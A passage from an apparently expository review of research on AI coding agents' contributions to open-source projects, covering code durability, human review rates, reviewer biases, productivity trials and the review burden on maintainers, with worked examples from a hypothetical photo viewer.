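Among human lines the figure was 25.0%, so Devin's code looks slightly more durable than people's. Yet this depends on a handful of giant pull requests, while in the ordinary ones well over a third of the lines had changed. Human code was less lopsided, with a quarter of its lines in the five largest pull requests. The hazard ratio for Devin moves accordingly:

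| What counts once | Hazard ratio, Devin against people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each line, leaving out the pdfme pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line, compared only within the same repository | 1.06 | 0.41 to 2.08 |

Lines in one repository tend to change together, often in a single commit, and the intervals in the table allow for this. If Rahman and colleagues had treated the lines as independent, the interval in the first row would have narrowed to between 0.88 and 0.91, and they could have concluded that Devin's code lasts longer than people's. Counting blocks instead of lines could have led to the opposite conclusion from the same pull requests. The comparison within repositories is the fairest and shows no difference, but only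 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, too few to detect a difference smaller than about threefold.

The results also depend on which files are counted. Some repositories contain third-party code or generated files, and regenerating such a file changes every line in it. Including these files raises the share of human lines that later changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one bundled file, and makes agents' code look far more durable than people's.

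The result for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code was more consistent. Their combined code lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 estimates, though the difference was significant in only 24. Copilot accounts for most of this result, with a ratio of 0.65 within the same repositories. The data don't show whether its code lasted because it was good or because nobody needed to change it.

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and agreed that agents' code doesn't change more often overall. For repairs, the ratio was 0.68 when they used keyword rules to identify fixes and 1.37 when they used LLMs. Neither ratio was statistically significant, and I would not weigh them equally.

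The keyword rules often classified commits differently from human readers, whereas Xia and Miller's classifier, which used rules backed up by an LLM, matched a human almost perfectly in a check of 100 commits. The estimate of 1.37 is also close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. In a further study that Rahman and colleagues mention, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a verified fix to the same file within 30 days were 1.62 times as high after an agent's pull request as after a person's. However, once Rahman and colleagues corrected for classification errors, repairs made up about a quarter of the later commits for both agents' and people's code. On this evidence, agents' code probably gets more repairs than people's, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

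### Building on agents' code

People choose which tasks to give to agents, so repository data can't show how the same task would have turned out if a person had done it. An experiment can hold the task fixed. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built such an experiment, CodeThread, from four benchmarks of real programming issues, including SWE-bench Verified.

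The researchers take a project as it stood before a particular issue was fixed and delete the bodies of the relevant functions. An agent then has to reimplement them. The researchers keep its version only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the issue. This gives them two working versions of the same code, one by the project's developers and one by the agent. The same model then tries to fix the issue in each version, and the benchmark's tests determine whether it succeeded.

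In 12 of 16 comparisons, covering four models on four benchmarks, the model fixed fewer issues when it built on agent code than on human code. It fixed more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer changes across several files. The gaps on FeatBench mean little because the comparison used only 16 tasks. GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points there amounts to two tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 6.2 points to one. The pooled result is more convincing. In the 454 cases where the model succeeded on only one version, it was the human version 64.3% of the time.

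The usual measures of complexity and length, applied to the inherited code, did not predict which version would win. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code treats bad input or errors. In the photo viewer, that might look like this:

```python
# the project's version
def load(path):
    return decode(read(path))   # raises DecodeError on a damaged file

# an agent's version
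def load(path):
    try:
        return decode(read(path))
    except DecodeError:
        return None
```

Both versions open every undamaged picture and pass the test suite, which contains no damaged ones. Later, the project wants to show users a list of damaged files, and a contributor writes code that catches `DecodeError`. With the agent's version, the error never reaches this code, so the list stays empty. A contributor who knew the original behaviour could spot this by reading the function. An LLM that examined the failures on agent code could trace only about a fifth of them to a change of this kind.

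CodeThread compares AI drafts that no one had read with human-written code that projects had already accepted, and the models may have seen that code during training. Agents also made all the later edits. Patel and colleagues did not test how people cope with agents' code, because that would have required recruiting many developers.

For *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues recruited 151 developers, nearly all professionals. In the first phase, in late 2024, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and others did so without one. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. The researchers had set out this design in advance in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024).

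The second group of developers took about as long to extend AI-assisted code as other code, and the quality of the result did not differ significantly either. Any benefit from the assistant was small at most and very uncertain. This is the only randomised evidence here on people inheriting AI-assisted code, and it is somewhat reassuring. But finding no significant difference does not prove that the two kinds of code are equal, especially when only about half of the 151 participants took part in the second phase. Many of them did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' own time estimates. Only the handover of code was randomised, and the developers who used AI in the first phase already liked working with it. Borg works for CodeScene, whose quality score the trial used.

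The main difference between the trial and CodeThread is that people wrote the trial's solutions with AI help, while CodeThread's agents worked alone. That could explain why the trial found no penalty, but so could its simpler task, its older tools, or its use of people rather than agents to make the later changes.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Both experiments stop after one further change, but small problems might accumulate over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in 806 open-source repositories that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 similar repositories that had not.

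Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same months. If code warnings rose from 100 to 150 in projects with Cursor and from 100 to 115 in similar projects without it, the estimated effect would be 150 ÷ 115, or about 30% more warnings. The comparison removes trends that affect both groups, but it is valid only if both would have changed at the same rate without Cursor.

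A study by He and colleagues found about 30% more warnings from automated code analysis and a 42% increase in a score for how hard the code is to follow. These estimates adjust for the size of the codebase, so growth alone should not explain them. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this increase disappeared after two months. Further modelling suggested that the accumulated warnings and complexity contributed to the slowdown.

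However, warnings and complexity scores are not bugs, and in CodeThread the complexity of inherited code did not predict whether a later edit would fail. Half of the 806 repositories had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not carry over to large projects with strict review. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not how much of the code it wrote. The study gives reason for caution when a small project suddenly produces much more code, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of any single contribution.

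### Had anyone reviewed the code?

None of these studies separates code that a contributor had carefully read and tested from code that nobody had read. All of them predate the models released in autumn 2026.

| Study | Human review of the AI-assisted code | Tools or models |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Known only as a share of each project's pull requests | Several agents pooled, model versions not given |
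| Kraishan | Records for 5% of Codex's pull requests, up to 51% of Copilot's | Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, as of 2024–25 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Merged code, amount of checking unknown | The same five agents, as of 2024–25 |
| Patel and colleagues | None | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Borg and colleagues | Developers worked on the code themselves, amount of checking unknown | Assistants of late 2024, mostly before coding agents |
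| He and colleagues | Unknown | Cursor, with whichever models its users chose |

Xia and Miller come closest to testing review itself. For each of 177 projects, they calculated a hazard ratio comparing how soon agents' lines and human lines were changed, then looked for project characteristics associated with a larger gap. The clearest was the share of merged pull requests that had received no code review. The ratio was an estimated 1.75 times as high in a project that reviewed nothing as in one that reviewed everything, or about 6% higher for every 10 percentage points more pull requests left unreviewed.

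The comparison is with human-written lines in the same project, so the link can't simply mean that projects with little review rewrite everything quickly. The link is still weak. The 95% interval runs from 1.01 to 3.04, or from almost nothing to about 12% for every 10 points, and the six characteristics in the model together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. The outcome also includes later changes of every kind, such as new features, so the result does not show that unreviewed merging leads to more repairs. Xia and Miller suggest that weak testing pointed in the same direction, but their estimate for testing was in the opposite direction and not significant.

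Of the five agents that Chung and Hassan studied, Codex had the smallest share of reverted changes, even though most of the pull requests from OpenAI's tools had no recorded review stage. This doesn't fit a simple account in which review leads to fewer reverts. Some people who merged their own Codex pull requests will have read the code carefully first, while others will have merged it unread and repaired it later without calling the repair a revert.

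## What does human review catch, and does it leave any time saved?

Most pull requests from coding agents show no sign that a person reviewed them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 33,596 agent pull requests as the merge-rate table above and found no recorded review for 61.4%. AI tools alone reviewed another 22.7%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

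That last figure is generous in one way, because it counts any comment by a person, including "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). More than a quarter of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check.

In another way, the figure is too low, because a maintainer may read every line and approve the change without writing anything, and Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed. The record also leaves out whatever contributors checked before opening the pull request. About two-thirds of these pull requests came from Codex, whose users often merge their own pull requests, so if they checked the code, they probably did so in private.

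Projects also don't seem to neglect agents' pull requests in particular. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. A rule that somebody must review all AI-assisted code would therefore require more review than many projects visibly do for any code.

### Merged or closed without a comment

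In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied the code in 4,762 "silent" pull requests from AI agents, which popular Python projects merged or closed without any comments. The researchers ran automated analysis on each project before and after the change. For rejected pull requests, they merged the change into a private copy to see what it would have done.

Total complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the code, rose in 36.9% of cases and fell in 3.2%. Code-quality warnings rose in 30.6% and fell in 9.7%. The number of security warnings stayed the same in 98.5% of cases.

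Hasan and colleagues warn that merging without discussion can gradually make a project more complex. Ordinary growth can too, since almost any new feature adds paths through the code, and the study has no human pull requests for comparison.

They also conclude that the accepted and rejected changes are too alike for quality to explain the decisions. Their figures for Codex, which made 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, suggest otherwise. Quality warnings rose in 29.8% of accepted Codex changes and 46.6% of rejected ones, a sizeable gap with about 200 rejections. Perhaps somebody read the code before deciding, or perhaps projects turned down larger changes, which tend to trigger more warnings. Either way, a lack of review comments is poor evidence that nobody read the code.

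### Checking a patch step by step

Suppose that deleting a picture in the photo viewer leaves a blank window, and an issue asks for the next picture to appear instead. An agent writes this:

```python
def delete_current(self):
    """Delete the current picture and show the next one."""
    os.remove(self.photos[self.index])
    del self.photos[self.index]
    self.show(self.photos[self.index])
```

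The contributor should start with the intent, preferably by writing down what the issue requires before opening the diff. Omissions are harder to notice after reading a confidently written solution. Here the issue doesn't specify what should happen after the last picture, so the contributor has to decide or ask.

The next step is to check the behaviour, which is easiest with real values. If the folder holds pictures A, B and C, and B is on the screen, `self.index` is 1 because Python counts from zero. Deleting B moves C into position 1, so the viewer shows C, as requested in the issue.

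Then the contributor tests the edge cases. If C is on the screen, `self.index` is 2, but after the deletion the list has only positions 0 and 1. The program crashes after it has already deleted the file. Deleting the only picture in a folder fails in the same way.

To judge fit, the contributor has to search outside the diff for other code that deletes files, because the function itself doesn't show how the project normally does it. If the viewer moves pictures to the system's trash everywhere else, `os.remove` is the worst fault in the patch, since it erases them permanently.

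Finally, the contributor reads the agent's test. If the test deletes the middle picture of three, it will pass. The contributor needs three more tests: one that deletes the last picture, one that deletes the only picture, and one that checks for the deleted file in the trash.

The function is short and its description is accurate for most pictures, so a reviewer who checks the code only against that description may well approve it. In a person's code, a clumsy passage or an apologetic comment sometimes shows where the author was unsure. Generated code tends to lack these signs, so the reviewer has less help deciding where to slow down. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, a study plan registered in 2026, lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking, among the risks of programming with AI. Experiments on how reviewers behave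 have produced more mixed results.

### What reviewers do when they know that AI wrote the code

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-authored changes. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% reported wanting more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request than a human one. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. They also put more weight on working through critical cases themselves and less on test coverage, which is sensible given how weak many agents' tests are. These findings are all self-reported.

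*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to study how 32 practitioners reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the study did not measure whether participants found them, so it does not show whether the extra time helped.

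In a larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the ratings or the number of comments. But the same code got better ratings for quality, readability and security when the author appeared to be a principal engineer rather than a junior one. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers made at least one comment compulsory.

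Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code, so the result may not carry over to projects where many people distrust AI. The effect of seniority is a more general worry. It resembles the case of Levin's kernel patch, where the maintainer trusted a respected author and missed the dropped marker. Open-source projects have good reason to trust regular contributors, but that trust is a weaker guide to the code's quality when the contributor didn't write it.

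A good explanation can also persuade reviewers. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals pairs of patches for real vulnerabilities and asked them to choose the better one. Besides correctness, participants favoured patches that made clear how they fixed the problem, preserved the program's functions and looked easy to apply. LLMs had written every patch, but after each choice the researchers told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two. Some then switched to the supposedly human patch, but most ignored the information.

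The most direct evidence on mistakes comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman, Alam and colleagues summarise. It asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code change. Labelling the change as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. This is an argument for limiting the size and complexity of contributions, whoever wrote them.

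Most of this concerns people reviewing somebody else's change. A contributor checking an agent's draft, however, has chosen the tool and may already be hoping to be finished. In an older experiment by Perry and colleagues, also summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident it was secure.

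None of these results measures what share of the faults in LLM-written code a careful reviewer finds. There also appears to be no experiment in which contributors review and edit some of the generated patches, and those patches are compared with the same ones left unedited. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. METR's maintainers judged unreviewed patches blind, and contributors could spend an hour on each patch in a second group before the maintainers saw it. Until someone runs such a test, the case for human review rests on indirect evidence and on the reasonable assumption that people who look for faults find some.

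### Do people understand code they delegated?

Many projects also expect contributors to be able to explain their changes. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a similar ability in a randomised trial with 52 programmers, most of whom had coded for at least seven years. All were new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

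Participants who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned from resolving them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent several minutes writing questions for the AI.

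From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Way of working | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
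| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last row is closest to human-reviewed output. The people in that row took four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored more than twice as high. But there were only two of them, and they chose their own way of working, so they may have been more careful or more able programmers. Weighted by the number of people, the bottom three rows average about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. It seems possible to use an assistant and still understand the result, though this trial can't show that telling people to ask more questions would improve their understanding.

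The participants in the third row, who had the AI check their work, took the longest and learned the least. Their results suggest that an AI check shouldn't count as review.

The trial measured how much people learned about an unfamiliar library in half an hour. A maintainer who delegates a routine fix in a program they have known for ten years has less to learn. A newcomer's first contribution is closer to what the trial tested, and the debugging gap matters there because the newcomer may have to repair the change after a maintainer finds a fault. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require less involvement from the user than a chat assistant, but they did not test one.

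### Does careful checking use up the time saved?

In early 2025, human review apparently took up some time that AI had not saved. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their large, mature open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

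Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Contributors' own estimates of the time they save therefore appear unreliable.

Three-quarters of these developers said they read every line of generated code, all said they had to modify it, and they accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. But checking doesn't account for the whole slowdown. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with AI allowed. In the analysed screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 of those 119 minutes. Without that work, they would still have needed about 108. This estimate is rough because the recordings cover only a fraction of the tasks, and time spent testing and debugging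 generated code falls into another category. Still, skipping the review would probably not have made those AI tools worthwhile for these developers.

The trial also provides perhaps the best evidence so far that LLM-assisted code can meet a strict project's standards after a person has checked it. The pull requests went through the projects' normal review, and developers spent about as long on revisions afterwards whether or not they had been allowed to use AI. Becker and colleagues judged the two sets to be similar in quality. However, the developers who checked the code had made 1,500 commits to their projects on average, and someone new to a project might do much worse with the same tools.

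METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect and a modest slowdown.

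METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. Using AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 85, a saving of 15%. If the developer held back those three tasks, the trial would show no saving.

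METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people. Time had become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, the hours with and without AI weren't spent on equivalent work. METR considers the data very weak evidence for the size of any speed-up and is redesigning its studies.

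Newer figures suggest larger gains, though none comes from a trial of this kind. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the researchers' total output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Volunteers on a photo viewer may also have less opportunity to use the tools well than an AI company's staff.

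A contributor using current agents probably saves time on many tasks, even after checking the work properly. How much time is unclear, and must depend on how well they know the code. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri et al., 2026) reports that, of 331 Microsoft developers asked what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described work they previously couldn't do. The second group may gain the most, since they would otherwise have contributed nothing. But people who could not have written a change are also less able to review it, and learning enough to do so uses up some of the time saved.

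Some of the checking may also move to other people. By May 2026, tracking data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams showed that individual developers were still getting more done. But the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that time spent reviewing pull requests, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

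## How much work do AI-assisted contributions make for maintainers?

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to do any checking that contributors skip. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that a contributor can generate a pull request in seconds, while a reviewer needs as long as ever to judge it. In GitHub's view, the effort that contributing used to take was a crude filter that kept out some people who could have helped, but most of those who got through had a real interest in the project. GitHub also notes that maintainers were sorting through waves of dubious reports from automated scanners long before LLMs.

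Under LLVM's "golden rule", the project should gain more from a contribution than its reviewers lose in time. LLVM calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. By this standard, a correct patch is extractive if it is long and fixes something nobody minds, while a flawed patch can be worthwhile if the bug is serious and the flaw is easy to repair. Contributors can improve the balance by making a change smaller, simpler or more useful. LLVM concedes that these judgments are subjective and leaves them to its maintainers.

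### The break-even point

With some illustrative numbers, the rule becomes a calculation. Say the photo viewer's maintainer spends 45 minutes reviewing each submission. A good submission saves the maintainer 3 hours of writing the same patch, and a bad one saves nothing. If *p* is the share of good submissions, the average gain from each submission is

*p* × 3 hours − 0.75 hours

This is zero when *p* is 0.75 ÷ 3, or 25%. The project benefits overall if more than one in four submissions is good.

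But the maintainer can use a coding agent too. If the maintainer could produce and check the same patch with AI in 1 hour, a good submission saves only that hour, and the threshold rises to 0.75 ÷ 1, or 75%, even if the submissions are no worse. When half of them are good, the average submission goes from saving the project 45 minutes to taking up 15 minutes more than it saves.

A maintainer who can spot bad submissions quickly can tolerate many more of them. If rejecting a bad one takes 10 minutes and accepting a good one still takes 45, the thresholds fall a long way:

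| Time spent on a bad submission | Break-even share if the maintainer would need 3 hours | Break-even share if the maintainer would need 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 25% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 7% | 40% |

This is why it matters whether a bad patch looks bad. A plausible one keeps the maintainer in the top row.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter in practice. The threshold may be higher, because merging a bad patch is worse than losing the time spent reviewing it. It may also be lower, because a pull request can alert the maintainer to a bug even if the code is useless, and its author may become a regular contributor. The contribution saves the maintainer time only if the maintainer would otherwise have written the patch. If not, the project gains a fix it wouldn't have had, and the value of that fix has little to do with how fast the maintainer can program.

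### Backlogs that AI made worse

In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) reports that the main repository of the programming language Rust had 1,281 open pull requests on 5 August 2026. This backlog is weak evidence of how much work AI makes for maintainers. Nelson, who wrote the policy, says that Rust has long had more people who want to write code than people willing to review it, and mentions only "dozens" of LLM pull requests before the policy. Even a hundred of them, all still open, would make up about 8% of the backlog.

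According to Nelson, LLMs add more of the work that Rust was already short of people to do. A large part of reviewing is deciding whether an approach is right and whether the project wants the change at all, and reviewers still have to make those decisions when the code is better. Some newcomers had been proposing risky compiler optimisations as their first contribution, which only an expert can judge, however tidy the patch is.

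Godot has had much the same problem. Its maintainers had been falling behind for several years because reviewing the engine's code is demanding and few people are qualified to do it. The project says it had managed to ignore the shortage until AI increased the number of pull requests while the number of reviewers stayed the same. It doesn't say how large that increase was.

Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. At 45 minutes each, as in the example, the extra 200 pull requests would take 150 hours to review.

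Lamb, one of the maintainers, thinks most of the new pull requests almost certainly came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review. This is a fairly strong inference from how the accounts behaved. One account opened 12 pull requests to DataFusion in under three hours, an average of less than 15 minutes each. Several accounts had each sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 in all. Lamb also still sees a lot of AI-generated code that works but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has.

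Projects that write about their review queues are presumably the ones with the most trouble, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that AI-assisted contributions cause the most difficulty where reviewers were already scarce.

### What polish used to tell a reviewer

Before LLMs, a detailed, well-tested pull request was a sign that someone had put time and thought into it. According to Nelson, this is why Rust's reviewers were reluctant to close pull requests and treated a newcomer's first one as a request to join the community. Lamb similarly believed that anyone who had learned Rust, DataFusion and the project's procedures well enough to submit a change had earned a careful review.

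Maintainers could once use polish to judge how hard a contributor had worked. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 50 of 100 first-time contributors have worked hard on their change and 50 have not. If 40 of the hard workers and 5 of the others submit polished pull requests, then 40 of the 45 polished pull requests, or 89%, come from people who made an effort. If everyone then gets an LLM and 45 people in each group submit polished pull requests, the share drops to 50%, the same as among all 100 contributors.

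Polish can also hide faults, as in the photo viewer's delete function. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found people complaining that polish makes reviewers less careful. The researchers looked for the causes of such problems in practitioners' public writing, without recruiting participants. They gathered Reddit threads that mention reviewing from 43 forums, and web articles from 68 search queries, worded in opposing pairs to find both sides of each question. After removing irrelevant material and anything from before 2025, they randomly sampled 1,837 threads and 1,263 articles. LLMs labelled the passages, and the researchers built a causal model from the labels, largely by hand.

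The sample therefore represents people who post about code review. Some of them sell review tools, and many have probably never maintained an open-source project. Agarwal and colleagues present their model as a set of hypotheses to test. It can't show how often anything happens and is useful mainly for the mechanisms that practitioners describe.

Most accounts start with volume, because one developer with agents can produce far more code than one reviewer can read. The reviewer then skims, or gets tired and stops caring. They also describe a feedback loop in which people who skim learn less about the code and get less practice at reviewing, so they are worse at judging the next change. Some accounts repeat the Krita maintainer's objection that nobody thought through the choices in generated code, and add that the reviewer then has to work out the reasons for them.

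Employers may also be less able to judge developers by their code. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025), a study of developers on public companies' open-source projects, suggests that junior developers have moved towards more creative work because writing code demonstrates their ability less well than it did.

### Why mentoring loses its reward

Reviewing a newcomer's patch often takes maintainers longer than writing it themselves, but they have done it anyway because some newcomers stay. If one newcomer in 20 stays and eventually saves the project 30 hours of work, each newcomer's first review saves an hour and a half on average, even if the project never merges the patch. That is twice the time spent on a 45-minute review. If only one in 200 stays, the average saving is nine minutes.

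Godot's maintainers say that reviewing is tedious but feels worthwhile when their feedback teaches someone who might one day become a reviewer. They find it much harder to justify spending their free time on reviews when the feedback goes to a machine instead. Nelson complains about contributors who paste a reviewer's comments into an LLM and then paste its answer back, since reviewers who wanted an LLM's opinion could have asked for it themselves.

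*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a pilot focus group at EuroPython 2026, a large Python conference. The group pyOpenSci, which supports scientific Python software, brought together fifteen maintainers of core scientific Python and Linux projects. They were people at a conference who joined a discussion of AI, not a random sample, though their views ranged from refusing to use the tools to embracing them fully. The organisers had expected to hear about the time that reviewing takes, but here too the main theme of the conversation, which lasted more than two hours, was the loss of human contact.

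Some of the strain came from not knowing whether a contributor was a person or an agent. One maintainer challenged a suspected agent and found that a person had written the work the night before. Participants also described "karma farming", or opening many pull requests on well-known projects to make one's profile look good. People did this before LLMs, but maintainers now see much more of it. One participant had been redoing bots' small fixes by hand to avoid giving an agent the credit, so in the break-even calculation those fixes saved the maintainer no work.

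### Studies of public repositories

Complaints alone don't show that maintainers are doing more work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) measured maintainers' work in Microsoft's open-source projects after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so the study compared projects in those languages with projects in others, using the same difference-in-differences method as the Cursor study.

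Peripheral contributors became more active. Those who had previously contributed least increased their activity the most, making 43.5% more commits and opening 17.7% more pull requests. Core contributors reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more revision.

This fits the idea that AI moves work from newcomers to experts, but I would be careful with the 19%. A 6.5% increase in reviewing looks too small to take up that much coding time, unless the reviews also became longer. Copilot in 2021 mostly completed code as people typed, so the study isn't direct evidence about agents. Microsoft presumably pays many of the core developers on its own projects, so they are a poor stand-in for volunteers.

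*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used newer and much larger data, following more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted every kind of tool, from code completion to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions for users).

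Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human work that the tools don't speed up, such as reviewing and preparing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other, at 0.25. If the two have equal weight, which is my simplification, the formula for one stage is

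output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With code and effort both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to about 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

The pattern is consistent with a review bottleneck but doesn't prove one. A project that releases monthly will still publish twelve releases a year if each contains three times as many changes, so the number of releases would lag behind the amount of code even without a bottleneck. Many public repositories also belong to one person, and nobody else reviews what goes into them.

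People seem to be reviewing more of agents' work in public repositories than they used to. In the GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues collected, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the person who ran the agent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer.

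### One company that doubled its output

The most detailed figures on review load come from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set its engineers the goal, in June 2025, of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the Cursor study, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold rise to developers' own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

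The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because its staff had grown too, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. After accounting for the pull requests that no person reviewed, each reviewer was probably handling about 1.6 times as many as before, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

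The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-labelled work. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures don't cover incidents or how hard the code will be to change later, and the company chose which pull requests got the AI label.

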